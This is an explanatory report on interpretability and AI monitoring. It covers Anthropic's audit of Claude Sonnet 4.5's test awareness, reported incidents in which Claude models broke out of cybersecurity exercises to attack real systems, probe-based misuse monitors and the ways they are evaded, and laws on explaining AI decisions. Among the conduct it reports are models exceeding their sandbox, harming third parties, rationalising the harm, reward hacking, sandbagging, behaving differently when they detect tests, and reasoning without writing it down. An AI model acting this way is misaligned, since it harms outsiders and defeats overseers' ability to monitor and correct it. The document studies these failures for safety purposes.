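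Strongly steering a network in any direction might damage its judgement, so the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random autoencoder features at the same strength. These reduced talk of tests less than the original directions did and produced no misaligned actions. This is a good control for the ten deliberately chosen features but a weaker one for the four prompt-pair directions, because the researchers did not scale those to a common length and some may have disturbed the model more than the random features did.

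### What the 8% measures

The 8% figure is an unreliable estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. It is the highest of 14 results, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to make its effects as visible as possible without garbling the text. On the other hand, steering may not have removed all of the model's suspicion. The sample is also small. Nine misaligned actions in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 16%, so this experiment can't establish that the steered model behaved better than Sonnet 4, which had a rate of 11%. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training, which may be why the model recognised them so easily.

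Other tests gave a different picture.

| Test | Answers that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | A few per cent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in more than 40% of the research scenarios. If the steering worked there, most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on that test was genuine. But on the honeypots, the strongest steering undid most of the improvement, so a developer who had run only that test would have been much more pessimistic.

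The researchers also steered the model during longer conversations with an automatic auditor. In one, the model managed a mine and learned that its runoff was poisoning villagers. Without steering, it called the scenario a test and declined to go along with it. When the researchers suppressed the feature for suspicious content, the model described the poisonings as a manageable trade-off and kept production going. In these conversations, the steered model mostly followed bad instructions, and the researchers saw little sign of it pursuing harmful aims of its own.

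Steering shows what a direction can do when researchers artificially change the model's activity along it, which may differ from what it does in normal operation. To check this, the researchers examined 1,000 honeypot answers from an earlier version of the model that still misbehaved occasionally. Among answers that didn't mention a test, activity in the four suspicion features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. Suspicion is therefore probably one of several influences on the model's behaviour.

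That influence may be innocent, since detecting a test may simply make the model's principles more salient. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that grew during training, though it calls these experiments "far from airtight". Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* also concludes that the results don't suggest a secretly misaligned model. Alternatively, the directions may mix suspicion with something closer to ethics. This seems less likely because the paired prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, but the researchers could not rule it out.

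A model organism could help here. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar project with models deliberately trained to act differently when they are being evaluated. Researchers know how such a model behaves when it doesn't detect a test, so they can check whether steering brings out that behaviour.

### From the audit to the release

The audit affected how Anthropic interpreted its tests more than what it did with the model. According to the system card, the company chose the safeguards for Sonnet 4.5 by testing its dangerous abilities, such as whether it could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The reasons given for that choice include no results from the white-box audit. The audit did contribute to a broader judgement that the model was "very likely" among the most trustworthy yet released, though Anthropic added that even perfect knowledge of a model's behaviour in contrived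 tests would not be enough. The company still recommended making white-box audits standard in pre-release testing.

Evaluation awareness had a more direct consequence for the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic did not publish its full results on scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. In a passage of the system card quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that the model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, and that it expected the model to be just as suspicious when it didn't say so. The company therefore no longer trusted the scenarios to represent real situations. Dropping the test is a reasonable response, but it leaves open how the model would behave in such situations.

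In 2026, Anthropic continued to examine models' internals, in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and then for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, lists white-box analyses alongside tests of whether the model could evade safeguards. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation and acknowledges that it may be more common than the company believes.

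### Four intrusions into real systems

By then some models had done real damage during tests. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic responded by reviewing more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July it reported three intrusions in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and it later found a fourth.

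All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve secret data. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.
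- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost identical to that of its fictional target. It downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It then broke into unrelated systems nearby, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried to abandon the task, failed because of another misconfiguration, and went on to attack a third party.

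In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It similarly told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin notes that the company later backed away from this claim. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic could have handled it better.

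Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), dated 9 September, reached a harsher verdict. It found that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and had recklessly pursued the task even when this could do harm. The company also conceded that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on Claude's own statements, which is a good argument for looking at activations.

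### What the transcripts and reruns had already shown

Most of the evidence came from methods that don't read activations. The researchers showed each tool result from the attack, without context, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The fresh copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. In the original transcript, Mythos 5 had clearly called the evidence real in about 1% of its actions. In the rest, it attributed the evidence to the simulation or didn't address whether it was real. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it treated them as actors in the exercise.

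The researchers then edited the transcript just before the model committed to the malicious package, adding evidence that the internet was real, and let it continue from there. The share of continuations in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with a live host on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of continuations.

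In this experiment, Mythos 5 behaved much the same when it was more willing to accept that the target might be real. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain the attack, whether or not that belief was sincere.

Opus 4.7 was easier to understand because it openly wrote that its target was real. It assumed that it had permission. Reruns showed what would have stopped it, without any reading of its activations. Adding a company registration record that made the target look more real had no effect, and the model still engaged the site in about two thirds of reruns. A banner on the site stating that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, mostly harmless reading of pages, and a clear prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero.

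Reruns also showed a weakness in studying one transcript at a time. In the original run, the internal research model decided to stop. When the researchers replayed the transcript from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the reassuring original outcome may have been lucky.

### What reading the activations added

Anthropic used two tools, the natural language autoencoder and the template lens (T-lens), to check whether the models' internal state matched their words. The T-lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes just before a given word in a large collection of text. If an activation resembles those that usually precede "perhaps", the lens gives "perhaps" a high score, even if the model writes something else.

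| Tool | Where the researchers looked | What they found | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-lens | Sentences in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated | Words of doubt at 11.6% of tokens | 8.2% in matched text |
| Autoencoder | 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation | Signs of "this is real" in 44 (19%) | None given |
| Autoencoder | 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 denied any real harm | Signs of rationalisation in 103 (4%) | None given |
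| Autoencoder | 210 answers in which the research model said it would spare real targets, then carried on | Signs of rationalisation in 10 (5%) | No reliable signs in answers where it stopped |

In one of the cases behind the 19% figure, Mythos 5 wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the description of its activation referred to a real one. The researchers counted such cases only if the surrounding text didn't mention that the environment might be real, so the autoencoder could not have copied the idea from that text.

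However, the verbalizer might have added that judgement itself, since it starts as a copy of the model and fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged most of this evidence to be real. The results for the research model count against this explanation to some extent. That model was also on the real internet, and fresh copies recognised much of its evidence as real, yet the tools found no sign that it privately doubted that it was in a simulation. If verbalizers always added their own judgement, a similar signal should have appeared there.

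The signs of rationalisation are harder to interpret. A description such as "building a justification for continuing" sounds like an accusation, but Anthropic points out that it may also be a fair summary of the visible text, since the model was arguing that it could continue. The comparison in the last row would be more convincing with a larger control group. The research model said it would spare real targets in 225 answers, and it went on with the task in all but 15 of them. If the control group consisted of about 15 answers and the true rate of these signs was 5% in both groups, the control group would show none roughly half the time.

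None of these readings tests whether the hidden doubts affected what the models did. The Sonnet 4.5 audit went further by changing the internal state and measuring the effect on behaviour. Anthropic calls the white-box results inconclusive on their own, though it says they weakly suggest that Mythos 5's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. It trusts the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience interpreting that kind of evidence. Its caution seems right. The assessment's main conclusions about bias and recklessness would stand without the activation readings.

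One result does support a check that doesn't depend on a model's words. Anthropic tested whether a language model that reviews transcripts would have caught the attack. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the reviewer flagged about half. In this case, removing the reasoning improved detection without any need to read the model's activations.

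Unlike the Opus 4.6 audit, the investigation didn't trace the behaviour to a definite cause in training, so the readings remain clues. Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release audits had indicated misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. The model had a task it could not complete honestly. To get the secret data, it had to break into an internal package manager, upload a malicious dataset to an imitation of Hugging Face, and use a stolen token to read a private dataset. None of Anthropic's production models did this. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs.

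The result makes such training a plausible cause of attacks like this one, but it can't establish what happened at OpenAI. The models were different, and Anthropic had made the break-ins easy on purpose, to test the models' willingness more than their skill. Only OpenAI and people it gives access to can examine what its agents computed during the breach.

Another problem with simulations, also seen with Sonnet 4.5, is that models can recognize them. In another of Anthropic's recreations, a capture-the-flag exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Researchers can't easily tell whether such a model would be equally willing to harm real people or acted only because it knew no real people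 were involved.

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic was investigating its own product in the months before it sold shares to the public. It chose which transcripts to study closely, designed the language-model graders that sorted the evidence, and decided how strong a sign of rationalisation had to be to count. It published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check how often the model called its surroundings simulated, but checking the 44 signs of hidden doubt requires access to the model's weights.

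METR, a non-profit that evaluates risks from advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments with different levels of access. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report and other materials for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR thought the report generally represented its evidence clearly, but wanted more analysis in some places.

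Anthropic's August risk report covered February to July 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, the report raises its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed fault that affects their behaviour everywhere. It gives four arguments for this, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training of the current models, and Anthropic's assessment of their alignment.

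Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on the company's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methods but affirmed that the risk is low.

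A reviewer with only the report can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. For instance, four arguments provide less assurance than they seem to if several depend on tests that the models may have recognised. But the reviewer can't check the evidence itself. Someone who doubts an activation reading would want to try the tool on other transcripts, or on cases where the answer is known, and a written report doesn't allow that.

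METR had much more access when it reviewed a different part of the same risk report, on AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different subjects, so their different findings can't be attributed to access alone. Still, a company is unlikely to publish a disagreement about whether its own model has crossed a threshold.

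In September, Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate the four intrusions for at least eight weeks, with access to additional transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers a further step in October and the questions it raises about independence. Evaluators who work inside a company can see far more than those outside it, but they depend on its continued cooperation.

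Outsiders have found serious problems without access to a model's internals. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October, alongside an independent report. The prospect of outside review also helped Anthropic find a set of transcripts that its first search had missed, including those of the fourth intrusion. Its staff noticed them only while collecting material to share with METR.

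## Observation of activation monitors in live services

An incident investigation starts after the damage is done. A monitor that runs during a conversation could prevent some of that damage, but it has to check every conversation, nearly all of which are harmless. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both built such monitors from probes, the simple classifiers that read activations.

Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using Google's open Gemma models. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitoring model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

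### Finding an attack in a very long prompt

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the user's prompt. These requests are difficult to detect because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. A student might also ask how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

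The simplest probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1. The average is 4.5 in a 100-token prompt, which triggers an alarm, but about −1 in a 900,000-token prompt, so the probe misses the request. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so an attacker could hide a harmful request in a large body of code.

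Using the highest individual token scores avoids this dilution, but a very long prompt is likely to contain a few high scores by chance. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers settled on a probe that takes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result. They trained it only on short prompts. Another probe, trained on long prompts, did somewhat better but cost 22 times as much to train.

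| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks, missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks, missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages, missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
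| Attacks using known jailbreaks, missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model monitors and has a similar overall error rate. But its miss rate varies widely with the type of jailbreak, as the two bottom rows show. It caught nearly all attacks that used published tricks but missed over 40% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. A determined attacker will keep rewording a request until one version works, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop this.

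Google has since put probes informed by this work into public versions of Gemini. The error rates come from test sets, some built from real traffic, so the live rates may differ.

### Ten harmful conversations in a million

Harmful conversations are rare, so even a monitor with a low error rate can raise far more false alarms than genuine ones. Suppose that ten conversations in a million are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It finds nine harmful conversations and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine. At the 0.7% error rate of Google's chosen probe, there would be about 7,000 false alarms.

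A service that blocked every flagged conversation would mostly block innocent people. A service can instead pass flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate monitor. The table assumes that this second monitor flags 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and normally flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Conversations the second monitor reads | Harmful ones found | False alarms |
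|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | None | 9 | 1,000 |
| With a second monitor | 1,009 | 8.1 | 10 |
| With a second monitor that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 1,009 | 8.1 | 500 |
| First monitor set to catch 99% and flag 5% of harmless conversations | About 50,000 | 8.9 | 500 |

In the second row, almost half of the remaining alarms are genuine. This improvement depends on the two monitors making different mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same conversations, such as a toxicology student's questions about poisons, the second check removes few false alarms, as in the third row. The second monitor also can't catch anything the first one missed. A more sensitive first monitor misses less, but it sends far more conversations to the second, which is more expensive to run.

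Google's researchers tested an arrangement like this in which the probe decided the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the uncertain 8%. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. Anthropic took a similar approach to search for more incidents like its four intrusions, but used a simple scan instead of probes. The scan reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

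### A month of Claude's traffic

Anthropic's monitor screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a version that used separate language models to check prompts and answers. This version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of conversations.

In the newer system, a linear probe reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes its answer. Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. If two conversations begin with the same chemistry question and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score on the shared opening, even though that opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. They also averaged the probe's scores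 over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word wouldn't cause a whole conversation to be flagged.

When the probe's score is high enough, a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55% and Haiku at 45%. This combination works well partly because the two make different mistakes. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and a language-model classifier agreed less than the scores of two language-model classifiers did.

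Anthropic tested the system on real traffic in December 2025 in a shadow deployment, which scores conversations without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. It needed about one fortieth as much compute as a single language-model classifier that checks everything, and one eighth as much as a two-stage system without probes.

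Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But they also measured 0.073% for their own version of the older design and 0.036% for the two-stage system without probes. The probe therefore mainly reduced the computation required. A low refusal rate also doesn't mean that most refusals are correct. At 0.05%, the system refuses 500 conversations in a million, and if only ten of that million were harmful, at most 2% of the refusals could be justified.

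The researchers also hired people to attack the system. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. The older design had 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts, equivalent to between three and four in 198,000. The lower rate is encouraging, but if the new system were no better than the old one, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

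False alarms hinder legitimate users, particularly scientists. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The pressure to reduce false alarms applies to any monitor, whether or not it reads activations.

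A new alternative to probes is to ask the model itself whether a conversation is harmful. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) do this by adding a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. That rate would mean 10,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, which is too many for automatic blocking but may be acceptable for choosing what to review.

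Unlike a probe, the model can also name the type of harm and give a reason. Since June 2026, its assessments have revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. However, the method relies on the model to report honestly. That is a reasonable assumption when checking for misuse by users, but much less reasonable when checking the model's own behavior.

### When models stop writing out their reasoning

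Developers usually have another language model review an AI agent's actions and chain of thought to catch the agent misbehaving on its own. This used to work fairly well. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better in almost every test than those given only actions and final answers.

A chain of thought is useful evidence only if the model needs to write down its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute has measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without written steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve only those that would take about 6 minutes.

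A separate test that also covered other kinds of task gave a similar result. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that are probably 15 to 40 minutes long. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028.

This trend will probably continue. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Both abilities make written reasoning less dependable as evidence, though neither proves that a model will hide anything.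 Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the Institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Developers want monitors that don't depend on what a model writes and that use little compute. OpenAI now monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, and describes the compute required as significant.

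### From suspicious users to suspicious models

The live systems at Google and Anthropic detect misuse by people, and most of the evidence of misuse is in the text of the conversation. To detect that a model is cheating or deceiving without writing so, a probe instead needs examples in which researchers know what the model was doing, and these are harder to collect than examples of dangerous requests. In the sandbagging game at the UK AI Security Institute, probes for deception also reacted to double negatives.

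Some research suggests that such probes can work. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by cheating, for example by copying a solution from memory when told to work it out. The researchers used simple artificial code examples to find a direction for reward hacking in the activations of open models. This direction also responded strongly to ordinary web text about gaming speed tests. The probes caught cheating that chain-of-thought monitors had missed, and they generalized well beyond their training data.

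Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and this study examined open models, not a live service. Reward hacking is also a much easier target in one respect because it is common, occurring in 50% to 96% of the study's runs, depending on the model and benchmark. If half of a million runs involved cheating, a monitor that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would find 450,000 cases and raise 500 false alarms. If only ten runs in a million involved sabotage, the same monitor would catch about nine and raise about 1,000 false alarms, making it nearly useless without a second check.

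There is less to report outside the AI companies. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), by two analysts at Barclays, explores how interpretability could help banks use language models for tasks such as regulatory compliance and investment advice. Tatsat was still giving talks on the subject in April 2026 (Bochman, 2026, *Beyond the black box*). This is research into possible uses, an earlier stage than running a monitor on customers' conversations. A bank that rents a model through another company's service usually can't read the model's activations, so to run a monitor it would need a model with public weights or the supplier's help.

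Each of these probes detects something its designers had already specified. Google's probe for cyberattacks isn't designed to detect whether Gemini has begun to flatter its users. A high score shows a reviewer only that the activations resemble those from known attacks, not why the model might have gone on to help an attacker.

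## What laws and official texts ask developers to explain

Google and Anthropic built their activation monitors by choice. No law or code described here requires a developer to run one or to examine a model's internal mechanisms in any other way. Companies do have many legal duties to provide explanations, but these mostly concern decisions, risks and test results.

### Reasons for refusing a customer

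An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a poor automated credit rating from the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the administrative court in Vienna held that the customer should receive at least the data used for each factor, the formula behind the score and the specific values.

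The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on the case in February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* cites a passage in the judgment ruling out merely handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. The judgment suggests that a company could instead tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

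Suppose the agency uses the following formula, with invented numbers, and the phone company accepts anyone who scores 50 or more:

score = 40 + 2 × years at address + monthly income ÷ 100 − 15 × unpaid bills

The customer has lived at the same address for one year, earns €1,800 a month and has two unpaid bills on record. The score is 40 + 2 + 18 − 30 = 30, so the company refuses. The company can find out what would have led to a different decision by changing one fact at a time.

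| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One unpaid bill | 45 | Refuse |
| No unpaid bills | 60 | Accept |
| Ten years at the address | 48 | Refuse |
| Monthly income of €3,000 | 42 | Refuse |

A useful explanation is that the records show two unpaid bills, and that the company would have accepted the customer without them. If the bills belong to a previous tenant, the customer can prove this and get the contract.

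American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a lender that refuses an application must state the main specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low. Under the rule's official commentary, one way to choose the reasons is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed.

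If an American lender used the same formula, people who barely passed might average four years at their address, an income of 1,900 and one unpaid bill. The customer would score 15 points lower than them on unpaid bills, 6 lower on time at the address and 1 lower on income. The lender would therefore give unpaid bills as the first reason and time at the address as the second. It wouldn't have to explain how either factor counted against the customer, so its notice could be less helpful than the explanation the EU court had in mind.

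If the agency replaced the formula with a neural network, it could still produce a table like this by rerunning the network with different data. It would also have to try some combinations of changes, because factors might interact. An attribution graph would be less useful to the customer, because it resembles the step-by-step description that the court considered inadequate, and someone would still have to translate it into facts about the customer. White-box methods might help a lender discover, for example, that its network infers ethnicity from addresses, but the lender would still have to give each customer ordinary reasons.

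If a lender uses a language model to make credit decisions, asking the model to explain them would be risky. Regulation B requires the lender's stated reasons to be the ones it actually used, and a model's account of its own reasoning can be false. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59.

Both laws are in force, and they bind lenders and credit agencies whether or not they built the model. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a similar right against the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system. The text, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, entitles the affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions with serious effects that are based on certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring.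 Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that it also applies when a person makes the final decision, unlike the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. According to an analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right is likely to have limited practical impact because the GDPR already contains an equivalent one.

It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't delay the article, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying credit scoring and other listed uses as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. A lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then.

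### Information for the people who use a system

Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, limitations and known risks. Where applicable, the instructions must describe features of the system that help explain its output.

Article 13 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The 2026 amending regulation did not change the article's wording, but it allows the European Commission to limit this and other requirements for some products if existing product law protects people at least as well.

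Developers also have little official guidance on how much transparency is enough. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards meant to support the Act's high-risk rules, the one on quality management.

A developer could probably satisfy Article 13 with thorough test results and plain instructions. A doctor using a system that reads prostate scans needs to know how many cancers it misses and which patients it works badly for. A list of the model's internal features would not provide that information. A probe that flagged unreliable answers might also be useful, but the developer would have to report the probe's error rates.

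American guidance on medical devices has a similar emphasis. In 2024 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* with Canadian and British regulators. It recommends telling users about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic "when available". A device whose workings nobody can explain could therefore still meet this recommendation. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers.

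A separate American statute gives some software makers a reason to offer explanations. It exempts certain software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A doctor can review a cited guideline or a test result, but would have little use for an unfamiliar direction in a model's activations, even a labeled one.

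### The EU's code for the most capable models

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their safety duties under the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

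Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to the European Parliament briefing, following the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

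The Code's safety chapter does not use the word "interpretability". It does list "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" as a possible source of risk, so a signatory has to consider it. The chapter's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, simulations, adversarial testing and model organisms, but none involves reading activations.

The most direct reference to a model's internals is in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.), which requires developers to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". (Gradients show how the output would respond to small changes in the network's numbers, and logits are the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities.) The requirement also covers independent evaluators, whom developers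 must involve unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified. The chapter gives at least 20 working days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. A developer might therefore have to make a white-box examination possible, but the evaluators could choose other methods.

Another clause requires signatories to use evaluation methods that are at least state of the art, which the Code defines as the forefront of research, beyond what companies already accept as best practice. If a white-box method clearly became the best way to detect a particular risk, this clause could make that method compulsory without any change to the text.

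That point has probably not arrived, even for deception. The Code requires developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging, and suggests techniques such as fine-tuning and better prompts. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, brief fine-tuning was the most effective method.

White-box evidence could be more useful for a different requirement, that test results should be a good guide to a model's behaviour outside the test. A signatory could suppress a model's internal representations of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and check whether good results depended on them. The experiment would also have to meet the Code's standards for rigour, which include controls for misleading correlations and results that others can reproduce. A search through a single autoencoder dictionary might not meet them, since training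 the autoencoder again can produce a quite different dictionary.

Signatories must also inform the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, about developments that affect how well safeguards work. One of the Code's examples is a model's chain of thought becoming harder for people to read. This reporting duty doesn't require a company to replace the written reasoning with a scan of the model's activations.

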